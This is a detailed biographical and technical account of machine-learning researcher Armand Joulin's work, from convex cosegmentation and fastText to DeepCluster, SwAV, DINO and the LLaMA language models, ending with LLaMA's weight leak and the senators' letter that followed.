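# Armand Joulin: a research career from INRIA and Facebook AI Research to Google DeepMind's Gemma team

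## Doctoral and postdoctoral research in computer vision, to 2014

Armand Joulin is a French machine-learning researcher known for work on the fastText text classifier, the DINO vision models, Meta's language model LLaMA and Google's Gemma models. He took a doctorate in Paris, did postdoctoral research at Stanford University, then joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the company's fundamental research laboratory. In 2023 he joined Apple for a short period, then moved to Google DeepMind to work on Gemma.

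A few terms recur throughout Joulin's career. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training changes those numbers until the outputs fit the data. In supervised learning, the data come with labels, which are right answers supplied by people, such as "cow" for a photograph or "foreground" for a single pixel. Labels are slow and expensive to collect, and much of Joulin's research is about needing fewer of them. Clustering sorts items by similarity without predefined groups. Joulin used it in the doctorate and again at Facebook in a method called DeepCluster. Self-supervised learning makes a training task out of the data itself, for example by hiding a word and having the model predict it.

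All of these methods must represent a word or an image as an embedding, or feature vector, which is a list of numbers that places similar items close together. Neural networks now learn their embeddings, but when Joulin began, vision researchers mostly designed feature vectors by hand. His doctoral papers use one such design, SIFT, which summarises the directions of the edges around a point.

### The thesis

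Joulin's thesis, *Convex optimization for cosegmentation* (2012), is about segmentation, which means dividing an image into meaningful regions. Which regions count as meaningful depends on the scene. In a street scene, a pedestrian matters but their clothes mostly don't, whereas clothes do matter at a fashion show. Joulin therefore took a whole set of images and treated a region as significant if it kept appearing across the set. Cosegmentation is the task of finding such regions in all the images at once. The thesis also applies the same mathematics to text classification and cell biology.

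Joulin did this research at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, and at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris. The main collaborators were Francis Bach, who specialised in machine learning and optimisation, and Jean Ponce, who specialised in computer vision. The papers give Joulin's affiliation as Ponce's team, WILLOW, and INRIA slides from 2011 also list Joulin among the nine doctoral students of Bach's team, SIERRA. Edouard Grave, later a frequent coauthor at Facebook, was another of the nine.

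Joulin's doctorate came from a different school, the École normale supérieure de Cachan, in 2012, according to his page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography. A list of theses at ENS has "ENS, 2014" instead, but the French thesis record also gives 2012. That record lists Bach, Ponce, Michael Jordan, Cordelia Schmid, Kristen Grauman and Dale Schuurmans alongside Joulin without giving their roles. Bach and Ponce, who co-wrote both of the main cosegmentation papers, were probably the supervisors, and the other four were probably examiners. Schuurmans would have been a natural choice because he co-invented the clustering technique from which the work began.

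### How the 2010 method works

Carsten Rother and colleagues introduced cosegmentation in 2006 for the easy case of two pictures of the same object against different backgrounds. In *Discriminative clustering for image co-segmentation* (2010), Joulin, Bach and Ponce wanted a method that would also work on thirty photographs, each of a different cow.

Suppose someone proposes a labelling, marking every pixel in every image as foreground or background. One can test the proposal by training a classifier on it. If the foreground pixels really do have something in common, the classifier will reproduce the labels from the pixels' features with little error, and if the labels are arbitrary it will struggle. Discriminative clustering searches for the labelling on which the classifier does best. Formally, the cost of a labelling y is

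g(y) = minimum over f and b of (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f·Φ(xⱼ) − b)² + λₖ‖f‖²

Here n is the total number of pixels in all the images. The label yⱼ is +1 if pixel j is foreground and −1 if it is background, and xⱼ is that pixel's feature vector. The function Φ maps the features into a space where a flat boundary can separate more kinds of data. The classifier's parameters are f and b, and λₖ sets a penalty on large values of f, without which a flexible classifier could fit almost any labelling. Because the error is squared, the minimum has an exact formula, g(y) = yᵀAy. The matrix A depends on the features but not on the labels, so evaluating each proposed labelling doesn't require retraining the classifier.

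This cost ignores where pixels sit, so on its own it can produce speckle. Joulin and colleagues therefore added a term from an older segmentation method, normalized cuts. For each pair of nearby pixels l and m in the same image they computed a similarity Wₗₘ, which is high when the two are close together and alike in colour. From these similarities they built a matrix L, the normalized Laplacian, such that yᵀLy grows when similar neighbours get different labels. The whole problem is then:

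minimise yᵀ(A + (μ/n)L)y, with every yⱼ equal to +1 or −1, and with each class filling between 5% and 95% of each image

The number μ sets the weight of smoothness. The authors used 1 for objects of fairly uniform colour and 0.001 for objects with sharp colour changes.

A toy example with two images, each a strip of three pixels, shows what each part does. The only texture feature is +1 for cowhide and −1 for grass. In both strips, the left pixel is hide (+1), the middle pixel is blurred (0) and the right pixel is grass (−1). The middle pixel's colour is much closer to the left pixel's (W = 0.9) than to the right's (W = 0.1). To keep the arithmetic short, the classifier is linear, λₖ = 1/3 and μ = 0.6, and a plain smoothness penalty of 4W for each neighbouring pair with different labels replaces the normalized one.

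| Labels (image 1 / image 2) | Classifier cost | Smoothness cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + − / + + − | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| + + − / − − + | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| + − − / + − − | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| + + + / + + + | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, each strip looks sensible by itself, but hide is foreground in one and background in the other, and only the shared classifier detects this inconsistency. The classifier fits the first and third rows equally well, since the blurred pixel could be foreground or background, so colour similarity decides between them. The fourth row gets a perfect score because a classifier can always predict a label that never varies, which is why the method needs the size limits. Among the labellings those limits permit, the first row and its mirror image, with every sign reversed, tie for the best score. The method can therefore find the two groups but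 cannot tell which is the object, so in the experiments the authors chose by hand, once for each set of images.

### Making the problem convex

Six pixels allow only 64 labellings, so a computer can try them all. Trying every labelling is infeasible for real photographs. Even after the researchers had merged similar neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels, a set of thirty images typically had about 15,000 superpixels.

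Instead of solving for the list y, Joulin and colleagues solved for the table Y = yyᵀ, whose entry for two pixels is +1 if they share a label and −1 if they don't. In the toy case Y is a six-by-six table. The function to be minimised is then a weighted sum of the entries of Y. A table that comes from a genuine labelling must be symmetric, have ones on its diagonal, have no negative eigenvalues and have rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. They dropped the rank condition, which left a convex problem, where any solution that cannot be improved by a small step is the best possible. Without that condition, entries of Y can fall between −1 and +1, leaving it uncertain whether two pixels belong together.

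Standard software for such problems would have needed time proportional to the seventh power of the number of pixels. The authors instead used a procedure that Bach had helped to develop. It writes Y as the product of a narrow matrix and its transpose, starting with two columns and adding more until it can verify that the answer is optimal. To recover hard labels, they took the sign of each entry in the leading eigenvector of Y, then sharpened the outlines with a separate segmentation algorithm. The guarantee of optimality covers only the relaxed problem, so the rounded labels may be worse than the best labelling, and the method provides no way to check whether they are.

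A pair of images took about eight minutes on average, and thirty images took between four and nine hours.

### What the experiments found

The method did respectably on small sets of near-identical objects. It mislabelled 0.8% of pixels on a pair of synthetic pictures of a girl, 0.9% on a stone, 5.5% on bears, 6.4% on dogs and 6.5% on a boy, whose head it missed. The paper labels these figures "accuracies", but they only make sense as error rates. A 2009 method by Dorit Hochbaum and Vikas Singh had lower error rates on the bears (3.9%), dogs (3.5%) and boy (1.8%), though it had prior information about the foreground and background colours.

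The harder tests used the Weizmann horses and the MSRC database, a Microsoft collection of everyday objects, where animals and vehicles vary in pose, colour and texture. The table gives the percentage of pixels each approach labelled correctly. "One at a time" runs the same algorithm on each image separately, and "all one label" puts every pixel in the same class.

| Class | Images | Joint | One at a time | All one label |
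|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, front | 6 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 64.0 |
| Cars, back | 6 | 85.1 | 83.7 | 71.3 |
| Faces | 30 | 84.3 | 72.4 | 60.4 |
| Cows | 30 | 81.6 | 78.5 | 66.3 |
| Horses | 30 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 68.6 |
| Cats | 24 | 74.4 | 71.3 | 59.2 |
| Planes | 30 | 73.8 | 62.5 | 75.9 |
| Bikes | 30 | 63.3 | 61.1 | 59.0 |

The gains from looking at many images together are smaller here than the idea suggests. Faces and planes gain more than eleven points, but most classes gain two or three, and frontal cars lose two. Joulin and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions' results look much alike on several datasets. However, the comparison favors the one-at-a-time version because it used the true answers to choose which segment in each image was the object, whereas the joint method labels all the images consistently by itself.

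The method's most instructive failure is on planes, where it scores below the trivial answer of a single label everywhere. The paper's text omits this result, naming only bikes and frontal views of cars as exceptions. The authors explain that the airport changes less from picture to picture than the planes do, so the algorithm may take the airport for the common object. Any method that defines an object as whatever recurs can make this mistake.

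### More than two classes

In *Multi-Class Cosegmentation* (2012), Joulin, Bach and Ponce let each image contain several kinds of region. The squared error that had simplified the 2010 problem works badly with three or more classes, because one class can be masked by the others. They replaced it with the soft-max loss, which gives each pixel a probability for every class and is still the standard loss for classifiers. They also replaced the hard size limits with an entropy term that rewards spreading pixels evenly over the classes.

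These changes made the problem non-convex. The new algorithm alternates between fitting the classifier to the current labels and adjusting the labels to the classifier, and it can get stuck short of the best solution. Joulin and colleagues therefore used a version of the 2010 convex problem to find a starting point, added five random starts because the convex one sometimes failed completely, and kept the run with the lowest final objective value. This was a notable retreat for a thesis with "convex optimization" in its title, but the new method was faster, taking between half an hour and an hour for thirty images.

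The paper measures scores by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. This is harsher than pixel accuracy because a large, easy background no longer raises the score. With two classes, the new method averaged 50.2% over fourteen MSRC categories, against 46.7% for the 2010 method and 36.6% for a method by Gunhee Kim and colleagues. The score for planes was still low, at 21.6%, because the algorithm grouped plane with sky and separated both from the grass. Adding a third class raised it to 45.8%. Over twelve categories with two to five classes each, the new method averaged 64.8%, against 58.1% for a multi-class extension of the 2010 method.

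For the multi-class figures, a person chose the number of classes for each set, and the score counts only the segment that best matches the true object. A user without the answers could not identify that segment. The authors acknowledge these limitations and suggest that the segments could still serve as a filter for a later system that discovers objects. Joulin released the code for both papers on GitHub.

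### Microsoft and Stanford

Two of Joulin's papers from 2013 have coauthors at Microsoft. One of them, *Unsupervised Joint Object Discovery and Segmentation in Internet Images* (Rubinstein, Joulin and colleagues, 2013), addressed the assumption in earlier cosegmentation work that every image contains the object. A web search for "car", for example, returns many pictures with no car. The algorithm looks for regions that stand out within their own image and closely match regions in other images, so it can mark nothing in images that lack the object. Michael Rubinstein and Joulin did this work as interns at Microsoft Research in Redmond.

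*Recovering Stereo Pairs from Anaglyphs* (Joulin and Kang, 2013) reconstructs the two full-colour views behind an old red-and-cyan 3D picture by matching texture across the colour channels and spreading the colours out from the reliable matches. It is unclear whether this work also came from an internship. Sing Bing Kang was at Microsoft Research, but Joulin listed his affiliations as INRIA and ENS and had European Research Council funding, and the paper has no note about an internship.

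Joulin then moved to the Stanford laboratory of Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind the ImageNet collection of labelled images. His dates there, 2013–2014, are an inference. The lab's alumni list includes an unnamed postdoc from those years who left to become a research scientist at Facebook, which fits Joulin's next job, and dblp records several papers he wrote with Li in the same two years.

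Two of the 2014 papers, both with Kevin Tang and Li, move the thesis problem from labelling pixels to drawing boxes. Co-localization means drawing a rectangle around the common object in each image, usually by choosing from a list of candidates. This involves far fewer options than labelling every pixel, and it suits the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from the 1950s that Joulin, Tang and Li applied to images and video. At each step, the algorithm replaces the curved objective function with a straight-line approximation, finds the best permitted answer to that simpler problem and moves part of the way towards it. For still images, solving the simpler problem means picking the rectangle with the lowest value in each picture. For video, where the rectangle should not jump about between frames, it means finding the shortest path through the candidates.

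Joulin's research expanded to include language in the same year. He worked with Vignesh Ramanathan, Percy Liang and Li on linking people in videos to their names in accompanying text. With Li and Andrej Karpathy, then one of Li's doctoral students, he also wrote *Deep Fragment Embeddings for Bidirectional Image Sentence Mapping*, which used neural networks to place objects from an image and fragments of a sentence in one shared embedding space. A system can then search for the sentence that fits a picture, or the reverse, by checking which fragments lie close together.

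## Facebook AI Research: word vectors and self-supervised vision, 2014 to 2022

Joulin left Stanford for FAIR in 2014 or early 2015. The Stanford alumni list suggests 2014, and dblp lists a steady run of papers with Tomas Mikolov from 2015. Mikolov had led the development of word2vec, a popular method for learning word embeddings, at Google before moving to Facebook. FAIR then had teams in Menlo Park and New York, and in June 2015 Facebook announced a third team in *Introducing Facebook AI Research Paris* (Facebook, 2015). Joulin later worked in Paris, but it is unclear when he moved, because the fastText and DeepCluster papers, from 2016 to 2018, list his affiliation as "Facebook AI Research" without naming a city.

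Joulin's titles are also unclear. His profile on X reads "ex director of fair emea" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa), while other accounts call him a research director at FAIR Paris. These could be two posts or two descriptions of the same post. Neither title shows that Joulin ran the Paris laboratory throughout, since an undated AMLD conference biography, *Antoine Bordes*, calls Bordes director of FAIR Paris. The same biography calls Bordes a "research director", so people seem to have used these titles loosely.

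### A roadmap for general AI

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), one of Joulin's first papers at Facebook, was unusually speculative. In it, Mikolov, Joulin and the linguist Marco Baroni proposed properties that an intelligent machine should have, chiefly the ability to communicate in language and to keep learning new skills. They suggested teaching the machine in a simple simulated world before it interacted with people. A scripted teacher would set tasks in words and give rewards for completing them. Early tasks would be very basic, such as issuing a command to move, and later ones would reuse skills the machine had already learned. They also conjectured about the algorithms such a learner would need, including some form of long-term memory.

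Baroni, Joulin and colleagues followed this in 2017 with a workshop paper on CommAI, a set of tests for such learners. Language models have since developed differently, through pretraining on enormous amounts of existing text, and Joulin's later work at FAIR contributed much more to that approach than to the roadmap. The roadmap's abstract is about communication and learning and doesn't mention risk.

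### fastText: word vectors from pieces of words

fastText is a free software library that does two related jobs. It learns word vectors from unlabelled text, and it trains text classifiers from labelled examples. Joulin developed it with Mikolov, Edouard Grave and Piotr Bojanowski. Bojanowski had come from WILLOW, Joulin's old team in Paris, and according to The Org's *Piotr Bojanowski* he joined Facebook in April 2016 after an internship there the year before.

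Word2vec stores a separate vector for each word in its vocabulary. This works well for common English words, but a Finnish noun has fifteen cases and many French verbs have more than forty forms, most of them rare. Word2vec has little data from which to learn a vector for each rare form, and it has no vector for a form that never occurred in training.

Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, gave vectors to short sequences of letters instead. They first mark the beginning and end of a word with angle brackets, so "where" becomes "<where>". Its three-letter sequences are then:

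<wh, whe, her, ere, re>

The brackets keep the sequence "her" inside "where" separate from the whole word "her", which appears as "<her>". The method takes all sequences of three to six characters, fourteen for "where", and adds the whole word as a fifteenth item. The vector for "where" is the sum of the vectors for these fifteen items. For a word absent from the training data, the method adds up only the vectors of its character sequences.

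To train the vectors, the authors kept word2vec's task of predicting which words occur near a given word. The score for a word w and a possible neighbour c is

s(w, c) = Σ z_g · v_c, summed over all the sequences g in w

where z_g is the vector of a letter sequence and v_c is the neighbour's own vector. Training raises this score for real neighbours and lowers it for words drawn at random, five for each real one. Because "Tennis" and the German "Tischtennis" (table tennis) have several sequences in common, whatever the model learns about one also changes the vector of the other.

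The benefits depended on the language and the task. On a German test of word similarity, the correlation with human judgements rose from 62 for the better word2vec model to 70, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. It was 66 even when the new model was trained on only 5% of German Wikipedia. On a standard English test of common words, word2vec did slightly better, with 73 against 71. In analogy questions about grammar, such as finding the plural that matches a singular, Czech accuracy rose from 55.0% to 77.8%. But German accuracy on analogies about meaning fell from 66.8% to 62.3%, which makes sense, as a word's spelling is a much better guide to its grammar than to its meaning.

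### A fast text classifier

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) starts from a much older tool, the linear classifier. The usual version learns a separate weight for every combination of word and class. Because the classes share no parameters, a class with few examples gets poor weights.

fastText puts a small table of word vectors in between. The program looks up the vector of each word in a document, averages them, and passes the average to a linear classifier. The class probabilities are f(BAx), where x records which words the document contains, A is the table of vectors, B holds the classifier's weights and f is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and B together, so all classes benefit from the same word vectors.

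Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. Joulin and colleagues therefore also gave vectors to pairs of adjacent words, such as "dog bit" and "man bit", which distinguish the two sentences.

fastText also speeds up training when there are many classes. An ordinary softmax computes a score for every class, which is slow with the 312,116 classes in one experiment. fastText instead arranges the classes as the leaves of a binary tree and computes the probability of each branch on the path to a class. The computation for each training example then grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, which is about 18 in that experiment.

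The main comparison was with two neural networks that read text character by character. One was a convolutional network by Xiang Zhang and Yann LeCun, and the other was a much deeper network by Alexis Conneau and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent and the time for one pass over the training data. The deep network's times are for its 29-layer version.

| Dataset | fastText | Zhang and LeCun | Deep network | fastText time | Deep network time |
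|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG news | 92.5 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 1 s | 51 min |
| DBpedia | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 2 s | 1 h |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 95.7 | 94.7 | 95.7 | 3 s | 1 h 9 min |
| Yahoo answers | 72.3 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 5 s | 2 h |
| Amazon, star rating | 60.2 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 9 s | 7 h |
| Amazon, positive or negative | 94.6 | 94.5 | 95.7 | 10 s | 7 h |

fastText reached these scores with vectors of only ten numbers, on an ordinary processor with 20 threads, while the neural networks ran on a graphics card. The card was an Nvidia K40, and the authors concede that newer software could have made Zhang and LeCun's network ten times faster. Even so, the gap would have remained in the thousands on the largest datasets, where that network needed up to five days per pass.

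The deep network was still more accurate on most of the datasets, by almost three points on Amazon star ratings. Joulin and colleagues questioned whether simple tasks such as sentiment analysis were the right way to evaluate deep networks. That seems the fairest interpretation of the results, because the words in a review usually show whether the reviewer was pleased, so these benchmarks did little to test what else the deeper models could do.

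The experiment with 312,116 classes used about 91 million Flickr photographs, and the task was to predict one of the photographer's tags from the title and caption. fastText got 46.1% right after less than 14 minutes of training. Tagspace, an earlier system of similar design, got 35.6% after five and a half hours. The mistakes show the limits of working from words alone. Given the caption "euclid avenue", fastText predicted New York City, but the photographer had tagged Cleveland.

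### CCNet: cleaning the web

This speed matters most when there is a lot of text to sort. Common Crawl, a non-profit project, publishes monthly snapshots of the web, and the one for February 2019 had 24 terabytes of text from roughly three billion pages. Much of it was menus, cookie warnings and lists of keywords. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a pipeline for turning such snapshots into training data in many languages. Joulin and Grave were its last two authors.

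The pipeline begins by removing repeated paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text. It lowercases each paragraph, replaces the digits with a placeholder, strips punctuation and accents, and computes a short numerical fingerprint of what is left. It then drops any paragraph whose fingerprint has already appeared. Comparing the whole snapshot at once would have taken too much memory, so the researchers looked for duplicates within blocks of about 3% of the snapshot, and copies in different blocks could survive.

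Next, a fastText classifier identifies the language of each page. It recognises 176 languages and processes about a thousand documents a second on one processor core. The pipeline discards pages that the classifier scores at 0.5 or lower. Wenzek and colleagues found that deduplicating the text before this step helped. Pages in less common languages often carry English cookie warnings, which can mislead the classifier, and deduplication removes many of them.

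The new part was a measure of quality. For each of 48 languages, the researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia and computed its perplexity on every page. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a low value means the page resembles Wikipedia. They then split each language's pages by perplexity into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail.

Resemblance to Wikipedia is only a rough measure of quality. Keyword lists had high perplexity, but so did good conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. The researchers therefore kept the tail and let later users decide what to discard. The English word vectors they trained on the head were 77.9% accurate on analogy questions, compared with 62.0% for those trained on the tail.

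They also compared two versions of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on the head of the new data. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy over four languages rose from 72.6% with Wikipedia to 75.9% with the new data. The largest gain was in Urdu, from 57.3% to 64.3%, probably mostly because there was far more web data (2.2 gigabytes) than Wikipedia text (106 megabytes). English is a better test of quality because the amounts were closer (21 gigabytes against 16), and accuracy rose from 82.8% to 85.0%.

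Processing one snapshot took about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores and yielded 532 billion tokens of English. Meta's LLaMA team later used the CCNet pipeline to prepare its web data. fastText is still used for filtering. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), a dataset of about a trillion English tokens, was built using a fastText classifier trained to pick out high-quality pages, since running a large neural network over that much text would have taken far more computation.

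### DeepCluster: labels from clustering

Joulin's vision research at FAIR returned to the problem he had studied in his doctorate, learning about images without labels, but used neural networks instead of hand-designed features. In 2018, the standard way to get good features was to train a convolutional network on the labels of ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) wanted a method that could use billions of unlabelled images. Mathilde Caron, the first author, later led the two successors to this work.

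DeepCluster starts with a convnet whose weights are random. It alternates between two steps:

1. Compute a feature vector for every image and sort the vectors into k groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
2. Treat each image's group number as its label and train the convnet to predict it, using randomly cropped and flipped versions of the image. Then return to the first step with the improved features.

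DeepCluster can get its first groups from an untrained network because the convolutional design already picks up local patterns. A classifier on top of a convnet with random weights reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%. Each round of DeepCluster strengthens this weak signal.

The network can collapse, producing the same output for every image. The limits on group size that prevented this in cosegmentation apply to the whole dataset at once, which is impractical when a convnet trains on small batches. Caron and colleagues used two simpler remedies. When a group becomes empty, the algorithm splits a non-empty group to replace it. It also gives every group equal weight when drawing training images, so that the network can't do well by predicting only the largest groups.

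To test the features, the researchers froze the convnet and trained a linear classifier on one of its layers with ImageNet's labels. DeepCluster's best layer scored 39.8%. The best earlier unsupervised method in their comparison had reached 35.4%, and the same network trained with labels reached 50.5%.

Joulin and his co-authors acknowledged that ImageNet may have given DeepCluster an advantage, because its classes are all about the same size and the method favours groups of similar size. They therefore trained it again on a million random Flickr photographs and tested both versions on PASCAL VOC, a smaller set of everyday scenes. After further training on that set, the Flickr version scored 69.3 in classification and the ImageNet version 73.7, while the best competitor, also trained on ImageNet, scored 67.7. In object detection, the Flickr version scored 53.0 and the best competitor 53.2.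 The researchers still relied on some labels, using PASCAL's to choose settings such as the number of groups. The best number was 10,000, ten times the number of ImageNet classes.

### SwAV: clustering one batch at a time

DeepCluster must run the network over the entire dataset before each round of clustering. This took a third of the training time on ImageNet, and it makes little sense for a collection so large that training may pass over it only once. Rival "contrastive" methods had also surpassed it. They train a network to give similar features to two altered versions of one image and different features to different images, which requires a great many pairwise comparisons.

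Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, combined the two approaches in SwAV, short for "swapping assignments between views". The method makes two views of each image by cropping it and altering it at random. It compares the features of each view with a set of about 3,000 learned vectors, called prototypes, which act as the centres of clusters. The result is a code for each view, meaning a list of how strongly it belongs to each prototype. The network then has to predict the code of one view from the features of the other:

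L = ℓ(z₁, q₂) + ℓ(z₂, q₁)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the features of the two views, q₁ and q₂ are their codes, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. If both views show the same dog, their features should belong to the same cluster.

Collapse would make this loss small, because identical codes are trivial to predict. SwAV prevents it by spreading each batch evenly over the prototypes. For example, if a batch of four images is divided between two prototypes and all four are closer to the first, assigning each image to its nearest prototype would give them all the same code. SwAV instead requires each prototype to receive a total weight of two images, so the two images least strongly matched to the first prototype go mostly to the second. Finding the best even assignment is an optimal-transport problem. Three rounds of a fast approximate algorithm were enough to solve it, which took 35 milliseconds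 for 4,000 features.

The paper's other idea, multi-crop, adds several small, low-resolution crops to the two full-sized ones. The network must predict the codes of the full-sized crops from the small ones, which adds training signal with little extra computation.

With a ResNet-50, a standard convnet of the time, a linear classifier on SwAV's frozen features reached 75.3% on ImageNet. The best previous self-supervised result for that network was 71.1%, and full supervision gave 76.5%. Clustering accounted for only part of this gain. Caron and colleagues attributed about two points to the new loss, and multi-crop also improved other methods, including DeepCluster, by two to four points. SwAV's practical value was clearest when labels were scarce. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, it reached 53.9%, compared with 25.4% for ordinary supervised training.

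SwAV also made it possible to train on the kind of image collection envisioned in the DeepCluster paper. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021), Goyal, Caron and colleagues used SwAV to train a 1.3-billion-parameter convnet on a billion random internet images.

### DINO: a student and its own average

In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), Caron, Joulin and colleagues dropped the clustering step altogether. Their method, DINO, is a form of distillation, in which a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher. Normally the teacher is a finished model that somebody has already trained. DINO has no such model, so it builds the teacher from the student as training goes on:

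teacher weights ← λ × teacher weights + (1 − λ) × student weights

With λ at its starting value of 0.996, each step moves the teacher 0.4% of the way towards the student. The teacher is therefore a running average of past students, and during training it gives better features than the current student. DINO kept multi-crop, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives every crop, so the student has to match the teacher's output for most of a picture, sometimes from only one corner of it.

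DINO trains two networks to agree, which they could do without learning anything useful by giving the same result for every image. Either one output could dominate every time, or all the outputs could be equal. The researchers countered the first problem by subtracting a recent average from the teacher's outputs, a step they called centring. Centring alone pushes the outputs towards equality, so they also sharpened the teacher's probabilities to exaggerate the differences between them. The two operations balance each other, and DINO needs no rule about the size of clusters.

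DINO worked particularly well with vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information across them. A linear classifier trained on features from a base-sized transformer reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet. A smaller transformer reached 78.3% without a trained classifier, by giving each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space.

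DINO's most striking result was that the transformer's attention maps often traced the outline of the main object, even though it was trained without outlines or labels. The effect was much weaker in transformers trained with labels. Joulin's cosegmentation work had needed an explicit search over labellings to separate object from background, whereas DINO produced a rough separation as a by-product of learning features. Its 2023 successor, DINOv2, extended the approach to a much larger dataset.

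The group behind these papers gradually dispersed. Mikolov left Facebook in 2020 for the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics in Prague. Caron joined Google after finishing a doctorate shared between INRIA and Facebook. Bojanowski stayed, and an undated entry on The Org lists him as a research scientist and manager at FAIR.

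## LLaMA, DINOv2 and a short period at Apple, 2023

Joulin's last two major projects at Meta (Facebook's name since 2021) were LLaMA, a family of language models, and DINOv2, the successor to DINO. LLaMA came out in February 2023 and DINOv2 in April.

### Small models trained on more text

A developer with a fixed budget for training a language model can choose a bigger model or more training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter, or 200 billion tokens for a 10B model. They used this ratio to train a 70B model called Chinchilla.

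Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) objected in *LLaMA* that this rule considers only the cost of training. A company trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, and larger models cost more to run. If a small model can reach the same quality through longer training, it will eventually be cheaper. They therefore trained their smaller models far past the recommended point and found that the 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

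| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1,000 | 149 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1,000 | 77 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 1,400 | 43 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1,400 | 21 |

The 7B model was trained on more than seven times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, while the 65B model was trained on almost exactly the recommended amount. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the computation used for the 7B model could instead have trained an 18B model on about 370 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, the 18B model would have been better, but it would have needed about 2.7 times as much computation for every token it processed or generated.

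LLaMA used a standard transformer architecture with three modifications borrowed from earlier language models. Training the 65B version took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

Two-thirds of the training data was English web text from Common Crawl. The team cleaned it with CCNet and trained a classifier to discard pages unlike those Wikipedia cites as references. Another 15% came from C4, a public collection of web text, and the rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange questions.

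Touvron and colleagues used only publicly available data, unlike the developers of GPT-3 and Chinchilla. Anyone could download the data, but it was not necessarily free of copyright. The paper describes only one of the two book collections, Project Gutenberg's, as in the public domain. The other, Books3, came from The Pile, a public dataset.

The paper's best-known result was that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175B model from 2020, on most tests. The scores below are percentages.

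| Test | LLaMA-13B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 78.1 | 60.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| ARC (harder school science questions) | 52.7 | 51.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Natural Questions (facts, with 64 examples) | 31.9 | 29.9 |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 46.9 | 43.9 |

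Apart from BoolQ, the differences are small. GPT-3 was also nearly three years old. Even LLaMA-65B was behind the best models of early 2023 on MMLU, with 63.4% against 67.5% for Chinchilla and 69.3% for Google's PaLM. The team suspected that this was because their training data included too few books. However, LLaMA-13B could run on a single graphics card, so people outside the large companies could use it if they had the weights.

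### Joulin's part in LLaMA

Joulin says on his X profile that he led the LLaMA project. The paper lists him twelfth of fourteen authors, just before Edouard Grave and Guillaume Lample. A note marks Touvron, Thibaut Lavril, Gautier Izacard, Grave and Lample as equal contributors, and they are also the contacts for correspondence. Joulin is not among them. Meta's page for the paper, dated February 24, 2023, lists the names in a different order and does not describe individual contributions.

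Joulin most likely led the project as a manager. He was a director at FAIR, and machine-learning papers usually list senior researchers near the end. This is a guess about how the team worked, and the claim that he led the project comes from Joulin himself.

### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them. VentureBeat later reported that the weights leaked in March 2023. They ended up on the forum 4chan and the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

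On June 6, 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They raised the possibility of spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations, and asked how Meta had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse and how it was changing its policies. A press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), added that Meta seemed to have done little to vet applicants.

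The LLaMA paper reports risk tests for toxic language, social stereotypes and false answers, but none that measured how much LLaMA would help someone write malware or run a scam. LLaMA-65B truthfully answered 57% of a set of deliberately misleading questions, compared with 28% for GPT-3. The larger LLaMA models tended to produce more toxic text than the smaller ones. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that such tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

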